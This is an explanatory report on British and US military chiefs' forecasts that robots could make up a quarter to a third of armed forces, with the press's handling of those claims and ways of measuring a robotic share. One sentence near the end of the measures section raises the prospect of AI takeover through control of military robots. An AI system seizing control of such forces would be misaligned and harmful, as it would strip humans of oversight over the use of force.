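# Military Leaders' Forecasts of Robotic Shares of Ground Forces

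## What did the military chiefs predict, and in what words?

On 8 November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then Britain's most senior military officer, told Sky News that he suspected the country could have an army of 120,000, "of which 30,000 might be robots", and added, "who knows?" In July 2024 General Mark Milley, who had held the corresponding post in the United States until 2023, guessed that between 25% and a third of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years. These are the best-known forecasts of a robotic share, meaning the part of a force that consists of robots. The size of that share depends on whether one counts machines, replaced posts, tasks or money, and neither general set out a method of counting.

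Carter was Chief of the Defence Staff from 2018 to 2021. Milley chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from October 2019 to September 2023. The general term for such an officer is chief of defence, the highest-ranking person in uniform, who is senior to the heads of the army, navy and air force and is the government's main military adviser. The Eurasia Group Foundation (2023), introducing Milley on its podcast, described the chairman as principal military adviser to the president, the defence secretary and the National Security Council. The Hoover Institution (2025) introduced Carter in much the same terms. Chiefs of defence see more of what their forces are trying out than almost anyone else. But ministers and legislators decide what the forces buy and how many people they employ, so a chief's forecast is an opinion that commits no funding.

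Both men used the word "robot" loosely. On land it usually means an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), a land vehicle with nobody aboard. A person continuously steers a remotely controlled machine over a radio, satellite or cable link, while an autonomous machine carries out a task, such as driving a route, without continuous human steering. One machine can combine the two. Gizmodo's *UK Defense Chief Says Army Could Have 30,000 Robots by the 2030s* gave the example of the i9, a British drone then in development that flies indoors and carries two shotguns. Its software finds and identifies targets, but a person operates it and decides whether to fire. The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* reported that Carter had both autonomous and remotely controlled machines in mind. An army could therefore reach 30,000 robots with vehicles that soldiers steer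 remotely.

### Carter and Carleton-Smith in 2020

Carter had discussed robots on the Truth Trade Podcast about eight months before the Sky interview. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* quotes him as expecting "more robots in all of the domains", meaning land, air, sea and space. He said the machines would be smaller and faster than existing equipment and "probably, often, dispensable".

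The Defense Post also printed a breakdown by Carter of the army as it might look in ten years, without naming the occasion. It would have 30,000 robots, 30,000 to 40,000 reservists, 40,000 of "what we might call regulars at the moment" and 20,000 civilians, for a total of 120,000 to 130,000. This explains the figure of 120,000, which counts reservists, civilians and robots as well as regular soldiers. The British Army had far fewer regulars than that in 2020. Gizmodo, citing the Guardian, put its strength at 73,870 against a goal of 82,050. Compared with that strength, Carter's breakdown has about 34,000 fewer regulars and 30,000 more robots, which is close to a one-for-one swap, though he did not describe it as one.

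General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith was Chief of the General Staff, the head of the British Army alone, one step below Carter. His claim had the nearest date of any. In 2020, before Carter's interview, he said that he wanted human-machine teams, units in which soldiers and robots fight or work together, to be commonplace by 2025, according to The Defense Post. Army Technology's *British Army to become force of boots and bots* reports that he also told reporters that armoured fighting vehicles would serve as "motherships", or command hubs for robots, while swarms of drones would find targets for artillery with a longer range than the army had ever used. He said the army's future lay in "the integration of 'boots and bots'", but he did not wish to "prejudge" the Integrated Review, the government's review of defence and foreign policy then in progress.

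Unlike Carter's guess, this was a statement of intent by the head of the army. Carleton-Smith gave no robotic share and did not say how many teams would count as commonplace. The army's written commitments were narrower. The British Army's *Army of the Future* gives the nearest objective of the Human Machine Teaming Project as equipping one light brigade combat team, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, with robotic and autonomous systems by 2025. The same page states that "the density of human soldiers is reducing" in favour of smaller, cheaper and more plentiful platforms. This matches the direction of Carter's forecast, but the page gives no number. The UK government's *British Army outlines battlefield of tomorrow* lists fairly modest uses for such systems, including uncrewed vehicles that scout ahead or take aid to remote regions.

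Carter's Sky News interview followed on Remembrance Sunday. He was describing armed forces "designed for the 2030s", and TweakTown's *1/4 of army could be robots by the 2030s* quotes his warning that "you won't get there overnight but that's the direction of travel". His figure of 30,000 robots is the most quoted in the whole discussion, but the sentence containing it has four hedges: "I suspect", "could" ("can" in Gizmodo's version), "might" and "who knows". In the next sentence, which few outlets printed, he played down such figures, asking people to open their minds to "numbers not determining what we should be doing" and to look instead at the effect that the army could achieve.

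Later that day, on the BBC's Andrew Marr Show, Carter was more certain but less specific. Looking ten years ahead, he said "there will be robots on our battlefield in future", and added that there already were. He expected "a very different mix" of human beings and machines. Asked whether the review would recommend a smaller army, he replied that nobody had taken any decision. He was confident that robots would be present in about 2030, which hardly anyone would have disputed, but he had hedged the prediction that made the news.

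Commentators at the time disagreed about how much weight to give Carter's remark. Ken Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, wrote that the Chief of the Defence Staff "speculates about an army of 30,000 robots" (Payne, 2020), and thought combat would stay distinctively human for a long time because the machines were not good enough. ITPro's *It's too late to let slip the robodogs of war* complained that Carter gave a specific figure but hedged it with "I suspect" and "who knows". Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* agreed that he had set no firm target but denied that this was idle speculation, because robotic warfare was in line for more money in a five-year defence review, which the government had postponed during the pandemic. These readings are compatible, since Carter was guessing at the number but was serious about the move towards robots.

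### Milley from 2020 to 2024

Milley returned to the subject at least nine times in four years, and his wording changed considerably. *A Conversation with Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2020) is the full transcript of his webinar on 2 December 2020 with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He said the armed forces already used robots to a limited extent, for instance in bomb disposal, where teams had them "in small penny packets". He called it "theoretically conceivable" that at some point there could be entire tank units without crews, squadrons without pilots or a carrier group without sailors, and added, "I'm not saying it's going to happen, but it's theoretically possible."

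Milley was "not really sure" about dates and said the answer depended on whom one listened to. He thought it reasonable to expect that advanced societies would start to make significant use of robotics, artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles, precision munitions and sensors in combination in the mid to late 2030s or the early 2040s, or by about mid-century at the latest. He gave no separate date for the crewless tank units. He also gave no fraction for robots; the "third" in the transcript is his estimate that about a third of US forces were at the highest level of readiness at any given moment.

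A day later, on 3 December, Milley gave a shorter timeframe. He told an online forum of the US Naval Institute that robotic weapons would be ubiquitous within 10 or 15 years, or by 2030 to 2035, according to the Agence France-Presse report in The Jakarta Post, *Eyeing China, top US general sees tech revolution on battlefield* (2020). The wording is the agency's paraphrase, and it doesn't give a robotic share of the force, since every unit could have robotic weapons that were still a small part of the whole. The report does give a fraction for ships. Milley wanted a navy of more than 500 vessels by 2045, up from about 300, with at least a quarter of them uncrewed. People who remember him giving a robotic share in 2020 are probably thinking of this naval figure.

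Milley gave robots a smaller place in his argument in August 2021. *Emerging Tech Will Change the Character of War* (Kreisher, 2021) reports that he told a naval exposition near Washington that some 40 to 50 technologies, including uncrewed systems, would evolve rapidly over 15 to 20 years and change the character of war. The Pentagon's own account, *Milley Discusses What It Takes to Remain World's Preeminent Fighting Force* (Vergun), lists uncrewed systems with biotechnology, 3-D printing and miniature electronics. Neither report includes a forecast of the robotic share of ground forces.

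Milley's claim grew more definite in the first half of 2023. On a podcast that the Eurasia Group Foundation released on 21 March, he said that within 15 years, if not sooner, "significant portions of armies and navies and air forces" would be robotic (quoted in Business Insider, *Top US general predicts that much of the world's armies, navies*, 2023). In a speech on 9 May, which he adapted for print in *Innovation and National Security* (Milley, 2023), he put the horizon at 10 to 15 years and named "a crew-less or partially crew-less tank force on the ground". The word "partially" makes the tank forecast easier to meet, because an army with one experimental company of crewless tanks would have a partially crewless tank force.

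Milley's earliest recorded use of a fraction was at the National Press Club in Washington on 30 June 2023. He said that in the next 10 to 15 years at least a third of "the advanced industrial militaries of the world likely will be robotic", according to Garamone's report for the Pentagon's news service, *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era*. Reports of the 2020 and 2021 speeches do not support dating the "third" any earlier.

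Milley's June 2023 sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that a third of advanced militaries will be robotic, or that each will be one-third robotic. His later wording favours the second reading, and so does common sense, because nobody was forecasting a wholly robotic force for any country. He offered no calculation for the figure. His wording had changed from "theoretically conceivable" at Brookings two and a half years earlier to "likely". Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and Milley discussed that war in the June 2023 speech, but in Garamone's account he did not link it to the one-third figure.

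Milley was more careful in writing. *Strategic Inflection Point* (Milley, 2023), which appeared a week after the Press Club speech, was written for a professional military readership. Its passage on the changing character of war covers cheap drones, low-cost autonomous platforms and the use of robotics in supply, but gives no fraction for any of them. Milley wrote of the future in general that "the details are clouded in fog and mist", and that planners would not get it right and should try to get it less wrong than the enemy. He had made the same point at Brookings, borrowing it from the historian Michael Howard. This is a sensible attitude to forecasting, but it is hard to reconcile with a prediction of "at least a third".

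Milley retired on 29 September 2023, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *General Mark Milley navigating geopolitical tensions*, so he made his 2024 statements as a private citizen. At a Washington Post event on 13 June 2024, he said that sophisticated militaries such as those of the United States, Russia and China would "become robotic" over the next 10 to 15 years. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also quoted his qualification, "It won't be 100 percent". He said there would still be pilots, sailors and soldiers.

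Milley's most widely repeated forecast dates from 11 July 2024, at an event held by the news company Axios. *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039* (Ceder, 2024) quotes him as estimating that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, a figure he called "my guess". This was a weaker claim than the one he made at the Press Club a year earlier, when a third was the least he expected rather than the most. It was also narrower, covering only the US military instead of all advanced industrial militaries, although *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (Axios, 2024) reports that he added that other nations' forces would be "similarly designed".

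Milley was speaking about the whole military. Axios' recap of the event, *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst “the most fundamental change”* (2024), applies the share "across land, sea and air forces" and describes the robots as driven by AI systems. He did not say that each service would reach that share. If drones and uncrewed ships made up most of the total, the forecast could come true with the US Army still far below a quarter. Carter's figure was for an army, so the two forecasts do not measure the same thing, though they are often quoted together.

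About human troop numbers, Milley said only that they "will probably be reduced" as robotic systems came in. On weapons, he said "I lean toward humans in the loop", meaning that a person approves the use of force. He could imagine a machine making its own decisions and asked whether the world wanted that. Milley's idea of a robotic force therefore doesn't specify how much the machines would decide for themselves.

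Milley gave a horizon of "ten to fifteen years" in December 2020, in May and June 2023, and again in June and July 2024. Counted from those dates, the horizon ends in 2030 to 2035, 2033 to 2038, and 2034 to 2039, respectively. The repetition suggests that he was using a round number rather than working from a schedule. It does not prove that he kept postponing a single forecast, because the claims differ.

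### How the headlines changed the claims

Most people encountered these forecasts as headlines, and press reports dropped some of the hedges. The Defense Post and Forces News' *Britain's Future Robotic Army* both ended Carter's quotation at "robots", leaving out "who knows", and Forces News also dated the interview a year too early, to 2019. Paul's *British Armed Forces Could be Recruiting Robots by the 2030s* changed "might be" to "will be". When Milley spoke at an Axios event, Axios kept "could" in its headline, but its report began by stating that robots "will comprise up to one-third" of the US military and left out "my guess".

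The unit of counting also changed, from robots in an army, as Carter had put it, to soldiers. The Independent put "robot soldiers" in its headline, The Defense Post wrote of a quarter of British soldiers, and Sarzynski's *In 2030 Every Fourth British Soldier Could be a Robot* also narrowed the 2030s to the single year 2030. A soldier is a person who holds a post, so these versions imply that a machine will fill one post in four. But a bomb-disposal robot or a supply vehicle is equipment, and a unit can acquire dozens of them without losing a soldier. Carter is partly responsible for this reading, because he put robots into the same headcount as regulars and reservists.

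The change to Milley's forecast was larger, because he had not specified a unit of measurement. PJ Media's *One third of US military personnel to be replaced by robots* (2024) reprinted a Natural News article in which robots "could end up replacing" up to a third of the armed forces, and gave it a headline about personnel. Milley had put the active-duty force at roughly 1.2 million people in his May 2023 speech, so the headline implies a loss of about 400,000 posts. Milley had said that human numbers would probably fall, but gave no figure.

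Other outlets changed which force Milley meant, or what kind of machine. Periskopi's *A third of the U.S. Army can be roboticised by 2039* replaced the military with the army, which turns a forecast about three kinds of force into one about ground troops. The article seems to have been machine-translated, since it calls the general "Mark Milhouse" and credits him with views on "flight-free butterfly technology". The National Interest's *Here Comes Terminator* quoted Milley correctly but added that these systems would not be remotely controlled. In Ceder's report, Milley had said that AI systems could command and control the robots, which does not rule out a remote human operator.

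The table lists the claims as the speakers made them. Where a speaker gave a span of years, the last column counts those years from the date of the statement. Only Carleton-Smith's date will have passed by the end of 2026.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Claim | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | March 2020, podcast | More robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space | No date given |
| Carleton-Smith | 2020, before Carter's November interview | Wants human-machine teams to be commonplace | 2025 |
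| Carter | 8 November 2020, Sky News | An army of 120,000, of which 30,000 "might be robots, who knows" | 2030s |
| Milley | 2 December 2020, Brookings | Advanced societies start significant use of robotics, AI and other technologies in combination | Mid-2030s to about 2050 |
| Milley | 2 December 2020, Brookings | Whole tank units without crews are "theoretically conceivable" | No date given |
| Milley | 3 December 2020, US Naval Institute | Robotic weapons ubiquitous (paraphrase) | 2030–2035 |
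| Milley | 2 August 2021, naval exposition | 40 to 50 technologies, uncrewed systems among them, change the character of war | 2036–2041 |
| Milley | 21 March 2023, podcast | "Significant portions" of armies, navies and air forces robotic | 2038 or sooner |
| Milley | 9 May 2023, speech | A crewless or partially crewless tank force | 2033–2038 |
| Milley | 30 June 2023, National Press Club | At least a third of the advanced industrial militaries robotic | 2033–2038 |
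| Milley | 13 June 2024, Washington Post event | Sophisticated militaries "become robotic", though not 100% | 2034–2039 |
| Milley | 11 July 2024, Axios event | "My guess": 25% to a third of the US military robotic | 2034–2039 |

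## What would it mean for a quarter of an army to be robots?

Nobody can judge whether Carter's and Milley's forecasts are right without first choosing a measure, and the choice matters a great deal. *The Future of the Army* (Madrigal, 2014) reports that in early 2014 General Robert Cone, then head of training and doctrine for the US Army, said a future brigade might have 3,000 soldiers instead of 4,000, but far more robots. Carter's quarter counts the robots added, whereas Cone's is a reduction in soldiers, which a brigade could match with ten robots or ten thousand.

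Four measures cover most of what people mean by a robotic share. The last column of the table applies them to Carter's numbers, an army of 120,000 with 30,000 robots, which leaves 90,000 people.

| Measure | Formula | Result for Carter's army |
|---|---|---|
| Count share | robots / (robots + people) | 25% |
| Replaced posts | (old headcount − new headcount) / old headcount | 0% if the army had 90,000 people before; 25% if it had 120,000 |
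| Task share | tasks or missions done by machines / all tasks or missions | Depends on how much the robots do |
| Spending share | spending on robots / all equipment spending | Depends on what the robots cost |

### Robots added and soldiers replaced

A robotic share is easiest to work out by count. A force with one robot for every three people is a quarter robotic, and one with a robot for every two people is a third robotic. For the active-duty force of about 1.2 million that Milley described, a quarter to a third would mean adding 400,000 to 600,000 robots if the number of people stayed the same.

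If an army of 90,000 people buys 30,000 robots and keeps everyone, robots make up 25% of its force by count but have replaced no posts. The share by count equals the share of posts replaced only when each robot takes the place of exactly one person.

The zero case, in which robots replace no soldiers, is realistic. The British Army's 2025 target for one light brigade was only "enhancement", which *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (British Army, 2022) defined as using robots "in addition to an existing force structure". By that definition, the first stage of the plan replaces no posts. Robots become part of a unit's design only in the next stage, due by 2030. The army also expects a lower density of soldiers, but an army can lower density without cutting numbers by spreading the same soldiers over more ground.

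In Ukraine, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told the Kyiv Independent, "we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk". The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, by contrast, intends to replace about 30% of its infantry with UGVs, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*, and the headline describes a brigade in which robots will outnumber soldiers. Robots would then make up more than half of the brigade by count but would have replaced less than 30% of its posts, because infantry are only part of a brigade.

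A falling headcount is also poor evidence of automation. The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics 1 October 2020* (2020) put the British Army's total strength at 117,810, and its *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026) put it at 108,780 on 1 July 2026. The formula gives 7.7% of posts replaced. But the government announced a smaller army in 2021, and for more than three years from early 2022 more people left the regular armed forces than joined. Attributing the lost posts to robots would require evidence that machines took over the work.

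### Operators and losses

Robots also need people to run them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Carter's 30,000 robots needs one full-time operator. That would require 30,000 of his 90,000 people, or a third. Running the robots day and night, in three eight-hour shifts, would require all 90,000.

Early designs needed about one operator per robot or more. A draft sketch in Hatfield's 2019 US Army briefing, *Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Portfolio*, showed a control vehicle carrying seven or eight people for two robotic combat vehicles and a tethered drone. Two or three of them crewed the control vehicle itself, leaving roughly five people for three machines. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* concluded that robots attract Ukraine because they reduce human losses, not because they reduce the number of posts to fill.

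Better software should reduce the number of operators each robot needs. The British Army expects its soldiers to move from controlling machines to giving them tasks and finally to supervising them, with less work for the user at each stage. If one person could supervise ten robots, Carter's 30,000 would need only 3,000 operators. His forecast could therefore describe an army with a third of its people operating robots or one with about 3%, and robots would make up 25% of the force by count in both.

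Combat losses complicate the count further. If a robot lasts three months in combat, again an illustrative figure, the army needs 120,000 new robots a year to keep 30,000 in service. The count share stays at 25%, because it measures how many robots the army has at one time. Counting all 120,000 alongside the 90,000 people would wrongly put the share at 57%.

Three months may be too high an estimate of a robot's service life. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a robot-unit commander from Ukraine's Khartia told Euromaidan Press that ground robots once ran 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four near Kupiansk, because of mines and small piloted drones. At one mission a week, that cuts a robot's life from about three months to less than one, and an army would need 390,000 to 520,000 replacements a year to keep 30,000 robots in service.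 This is an extreme case, since no army would have all its robots on such a front at once, but it shows that a peacetime stock is a poor guide to how many robots an army would need in a war.

### Tasks and money

Task share comes closest to measuring how much of an army's work machines do, but it needs a total to divide by. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a number of missions for August 2026, which can't be turned into a share without the number that soldiers carried out themselves. Small Wars Journal does give a share, roughly 80% of Ukraine's front-line logistics, but only for one kind of task. If logistics made up a quarter of an army's work, that would be 20% of the whole. A small fleet can also do much of one job. If 3,000 robots handled most supply runs for Carter's 90,000 people, the count share would be about 3%.

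Robots' share of spending depends on their price. Small Wars Journal puts the cost of one Ukrainian ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so 30,000 of them would cost $300 million to $900 million. That is 5% to 15% of an equipment budget of $6 billion, a round number chosen for illustration. Buying that many robots four times a year to cover losses would raise the share to between 20% and 60%.

Real budgets seldom include the figures needed for this calculation. Hatfield shows US Army funding for robotics rising from $20 million in 2014 to a requested $353 million in 2020, but gives no total for equipment. The Association of the United States Army's *Integrating Army Robotics and Autonomous Systems to Fight and Win* reports a Russian goal of replacing 30% of all military technology with robotic systems by 2025. The 30% could refer to the number of items or to their value.

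Count share and replaced posts suit the generals' forecasts best. Carter included robots in a headcount, Milley expected human numbers to fall as robots came in, and neither gave a share of spending. From here on, the robotic share in a forecast means the count share, with replaced posts reported alongside it. For actual use, it means task share, because counts of robots in service are patchy. None of the four measures shows who controls the robots, which matters more for an AI takeover than how many there are.

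### Which machines count as robots?

Armies define robots broadly. Hatfield's briefing defines one as a powered machine that can act under direct human control, computer control or both. The British Army uses an even looser definition, a machine that gives "mechanical assistance to a user". By contrast, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires "a degree of autonomy" and classes a remotely operated manipulator arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

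A vehicle that a soldier steers the whole time is therefore a robot under the US Army's definition but probably not under the ISO standard. If 25,000 of Carter's 30,000 machines were steered this way, the ISO standard would count only 5,000 robots alongside 90,000 people, or about 5% of the force. The military definitions support The Independent's reading that Carter meant both soldier-steered and autonomous machines, but his own sentence is ambiguous.

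A count also gives small machines the same weight as large ones. The 22 programmes in Hatfield's portfolio include small reconnaissance drones, wearable exoskeletons and a robotic combat vehicle of about 20 tons. An army of 90,000 people could become a quarter robotic by issuing one hand-launched drone to every three people, but that would change it far less than 30,000 robotic tanks would. Carter's "dispensable" machines were presumably not tanks, but he gave no minimum size.

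The robotic share also depends on whether an army counts weapons that work only once, such as drones that explode on their target. An army that treats them as ammunition leaves them out. If an army with Carter's 30,000 reusable robots also counted 200,000 of these weapons in storage, its robotic share would rise from 25% to 72%. The British Army's later 20-40-40 mix avoids this problem by counting systems used up in action separately.

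### Who was in Carter's 120,000?

The number of people is uncertain too. Carter's breakdown of his future army included civilians, whose main job, according to The Defense Post, would be to counter cyber threats. His 30,000 robots would make up a smaller share of the army if one counted these civilians and the reservists.

| People included | Number | Count share of robots | Fall in headcount since October 2020 |
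|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars, reservists and civilians | 90,000–100,000 | 23–25% | No comparable figure |
| Regulars and reservists | 70,000–80,000 | 27–30% | 27–36% |
| Regulars only | 40,000 | 43% | 50% |

The last column starts from the Ministry of Defence's October 2020 figures of 80,040 regulars and 29,790 volunteer reservists. It shows regulars falling by about 40,000, more than press figures from the time imply. Digital Trends' *Robots could soon make up a quarter of U.K. army* and other reports put the army's strength at 73,870. That is close to the ministry's count of full-time soldiers who had finished their trade training, and leaves out thousands who had not.

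120,000 is also within 2% of the army's total strength in October 2020, which included Gurkhas and some smaller groups. Carter may have had in mind an army of the same size, with robots filling a quarter of the places. But his breakdown, unlike the army's total, included civil servants, so the match could be a coincidence.

Carter's evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee on 24 April 2024 helps to narrow this down (*The implications of the war in Ukraine for the UK's ground forces*, 2024). In reply to the chair's first question, he said that his earlier design for the army needed at least 82,000 regulars and 30,000 reservists to provide NATO with one division ready for war and another at slightly lower readiness.

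Together that makes 112,000 people. Carter's 120,000 cannot have been regular soldiers alone, since even the larger army he preferred had only 82,000. Nor can it have been that larger army with robots added, which would total 142,000 and be 21% robotic. He must therefore have been describing a force with fewer people in uniform than his own minimum, by 32,000 to 42,000 on his breakdown. His forecast thus implied a large loss of military posts as well as a large number of robots. Later in November 2020 he said only that personnel numbers "might" shrink through natural turnover, according to Forces News' *Military Chief*.

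This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his 2024 evidence. Carter told the committee that by "mass" he meant the number of people, and that the army had fallen below critical mass after the decision to cut it to 73,000. Less than four years earlier, he had outlined an army of 40,000 regulars. ITV News' *Army to be cut by nearly 10,000 troops* (2021) reported that in March 2021, when he was Chief of the Defence Staff and the government was about to announce the cut to 73,000, he argued that lethality and relevance mattered more than size.

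The war in Ukraine may have changed his mind, but the two positions are not strictly contradictory. He objected to "salami slicing", meaning cuts without a new design for the force, and told the committee that the army still lacked drones at its lowest levels, whereas the 2020 sketch was of an army rebuilt around robots. If an army cut the soldiers but never got the robots, it would score well on replaced posts while its count share stayed near zero.

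## What did the predictions assume?

Neither Carter nor Milley published a model behind his figure. Carter's long speeches from 2019 to 2021 and Milley's articles from 2023 and 2024 don't give a robotic share, but they show why each man expected so many robots. Both assumed that commercial technology would work in war, that armies would follow air forces and navies, and that robots would do work that soldiers do now. Their forecasts also depended on funding arriving on time. Both men expected rivals such as China to speed up the change and wanted people to stay in charge of the use of force.

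Carter was less sure than his figure suggests. On 7 July 2020, four months before the Sky News interview, an MP asked him whether new technology would mean a smaller army. Looking ten to fifteen years ahead, he replied, "We do not yet know whether robots are going to have an impact" (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Work of the Chief of Defence Staff*, 2020). In a September speech introducing a new doctrine for the armed forces, he still thought it would be "challenging" to predict which combinations of technologies would matter (*Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter launches the Integrated Operating Concept*, 2020). By 2024 Milley was more confident. He and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that "forecasts are easier to make today" because drones are everywhere and robots are increasingly in use.

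Milley argued mainly from history. In *Strategic Inflection Point*, he wrote that the character of war last changed fundamentally between the two world wars, with motor vehicles, aircraft and radio. All the leading powers had these technologies, but Germany combined them first and overran Europe in 18 months. He thought that sensors, AI, robotics and precision weapons were now causing a change on the same scale, and that the United States might not get 18 months to catch up. This is a better argument for urgency than for any particular robotic share of the force, because a new technology can decide a campaign while making up a small part of an army. Most of the German army of 1940 still marched on foot and moved its supplies with horses.

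### Commercial technology in war

Carter gave his reasons for relying on commercial technology in *Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter's annual RUSI speech*, delivered at a defence research institute in London in December 2019. Citing the research organisation RAND, he said that hardly any of the great military inventions of the previous century had come directly from a military requirement. He said most innovation was now in the private sector, so the armed forces would have to work with it. Milley and Schmidt had newer evidence from Ukraine, where a simple drone flown using an onboard camera can cost just $500, and ten of them can immobilise a Russian tank worth $10 million.

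That is good evidence that cheap commercial parts work in war. But these drones fly, and a person pilots them, so driving is a closer test for a robotic army. In ChinaTalk's *AI and the Future of War*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out that self-driving cars had trouble even on roads mapped to the centimetre, and that a war zone is much harder. An enemy can also corrupt the data that trains the software or show it inputs designed to fool it. The comparison with roads becomes weaker as self-driving cars improve, but carmakers don't have to design for an enemy trying to destroy their cars.

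Commercial technology also takes time to reach the armed forces. In October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the US military was "charitably five years behind" the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. On that estimate, robots in service between 2034 and 2039, the dates Milley gave, would run on AI that the leading companies had between 2024 and 2034. This delay could make Milley's forecast too early even if the technology carries over as he expected.

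### From air and sea to land

The closest thing to a worked example in either man's speeches is about aircraft. In his March 2021 *Chief of Defence Staff IISS speech*, Carter suggested that by 2030 a formation of eight Typhoon fighters could become two Typhoons, ten uncrewed Mosquito aircraft and 100 smaller drones. Uncrewed machines would make up 98% of the formation, and the number of crewed aircraft would fall by three quarters. He said the same was happening on land and at sea but gave no equivalent figures for an army brigade.

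Milley also treated automation of the three services as one trend. In a May 2023 speech, he gave a single time horizon for an air force without pilots, a navy without sailors and a tank force without crews, or partial versions of each. A year later, Milley and Schmidt acknowledged that automation had so far concentrated on air and sea, but wrote that "it will turn to land warfare soon". They expected ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war. As evidence, they cited Russian vehicles that launch anti-tank missiles and grenades, and Ukrainian robots that evacuate casualties and dispose of explosives.

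Those examples show that robots can do certain jobs on land, but an army may still change less than a fighter formation. Air forces fight from aircraft, so replacing six Typhoons removes at least six aircrew from combat. Most soldiers don't crew a fighting vehicle, so an army could take the crews out of all its tanks and keep most of its posts. Ground is also harder for a machine to cross than air or open water. The starting point was low too, since by Milley and Schmidt's own account no country in 2024 had begun to produce the hardware for robot weapons at scale.

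### Robots in place of soldiers

Carter gave the Defence Committee one concrete example of robots saving labour. He said it was already possible to link nine logistics lorries to one human driver, which saves at least eight drivers. He thought technology might save on jobs away from the front line, but he assured the MPs that an army would still need mass, meaning enough force to overwhelm an enemy, for the next ten to fifteen years. By March 2021 he was describing drones as another way of generating mass. If drones supply mass, they can stand in for soldiers, as his headcount of people and robots implies.

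At the July hearing, Carter also told MPs that he would "far rather talk about an Army of 120,000", a figure that included a reserve of 30,000. He did not mention robots as part of it. In November he gave the same total, but with 30,000 robots included. That total matched the army's actual strength in 2020, so he probably kept the existing size and gave a quarter of the places to robots. He also said at the hearing that he would not recommend cutting the army to 50,000, although his later breakdown has only 40,000 regulars. The two statements can be reconciled because the first was about the review then in progress and the second looked ten years ahead.

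Milley expected human numbers to fall too. But he and Schmidt wrote that Ukraine gives dangerous front-line tasks to robots "to preserve scarce manpower". An army short of soldiers will use the ones it saves elsewhere, so this example suggests redeployment more than a smaller force.

Scharre's favourite counterexample is the Gatling gun, a hand-cranked forerunner of the machine gun from the American Civil War. Its inventor, Richard Gatling, thought that if one man could do "as much battle duty as a hundred", countries would have much less need of large armies, and fewer men would face battle and disease (quoted by the blogger dynomight in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*). In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2018), Scharre called this a cautionary tale for autonomous weapons because the exact opposite happened. McMullan's *Will the Geneva Convention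 Cover Robots?* (2018) describes how machine guns in the trenches of the First World War killed on a scale that Gatling had hoped to prevent.

Gatling's mistake was to assume that armies would shrink if one gunner could do the work of a hundred riflemen. A commander with such a gunner can send the other 99 soldiers home, or keep them and have far more firepower. If the enemy has the same gun, keeping them is the obvious choice. The same reasoning applies to a commander who acquires robots.

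The analogy is imperfect because a Gatling gunner had to stand within range of the enemy, whereas a robot's operator can sit many kilometres away. The armies of 1914 were also huge for reasons unrelated to machine guns, such as conscription and railways. The example therefore shows only that saving labour on a task need not shrink the army, not that robots will make armies bigger or wars deadlier. Milley and Schmidt write that drones can spare soldiers' lives, but that civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that wars are becoming less deadly. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably still have to suffer and die before a war can end politically.

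British policy has not followed Carter's headcount so far. According to Janes, the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for an army of at least 100,000 regulars and reservists, including 73,000 regulars. Keeping that many soldiers is a bigger problem for Carter's forecast than for Milley's, which set no total, because Carter's fixed the total at 120,000.

### Money, and why the generals spoke when they did

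Carter gave his Sky News interview during a budget dispute. The Treasury had just dropped its plans for a long-term spending review because of the pandemic and would set budgets for one year only. The Independent reported that Carter told the BBC this was a "challenge". The Ministry of Defence had a £13 billion shortfall in its equipment budget, according to *Never again the lesson Britain's military establishment forgot*, by the Stop the War Coalition, a campaign group. The Canary's *Britain's top general reminds us what remembrance is really about* (2020), also a hostile source, quotes Carter as saying that he would argue for a multi-year budget because "we need long-term investment". The Guardian's report, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Robot soldiers could make up quarter of British army*, describes him as having "lobbied in public" for a long-term deal. In July, he had told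 MPs that "our job is to ask for more money".

The army was also about 8,200 trained soldiers short of its target, and Engadget suggested that robots could fill the gap. That shortage may have made robots more attractive, but it can't account for Carter's number, which is more than three times as large.

These circumstances help to explain why Carter spoke about robots that day, and perhaps why he chose such a striking figure, but they don't make the figure wrong. He had been talking about a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous machines since at least December 2019, before the pandemic upset the budget. The ministry also had an internal study of the next decade's technologies, the Future Operating Concept, which Air Marshal Edward Stringer described in *Thoughts on the future from the recent past…*. Carter kept talking about such machines after the government agreed, later in November 2020,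 to the multi-year defence settlement he had argued for. His Typhoon example comes from a speech four months later, in which he called that settlement "generous". The Delphi Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Nick Carter*, lists the rise in defence spending among the results of his work.

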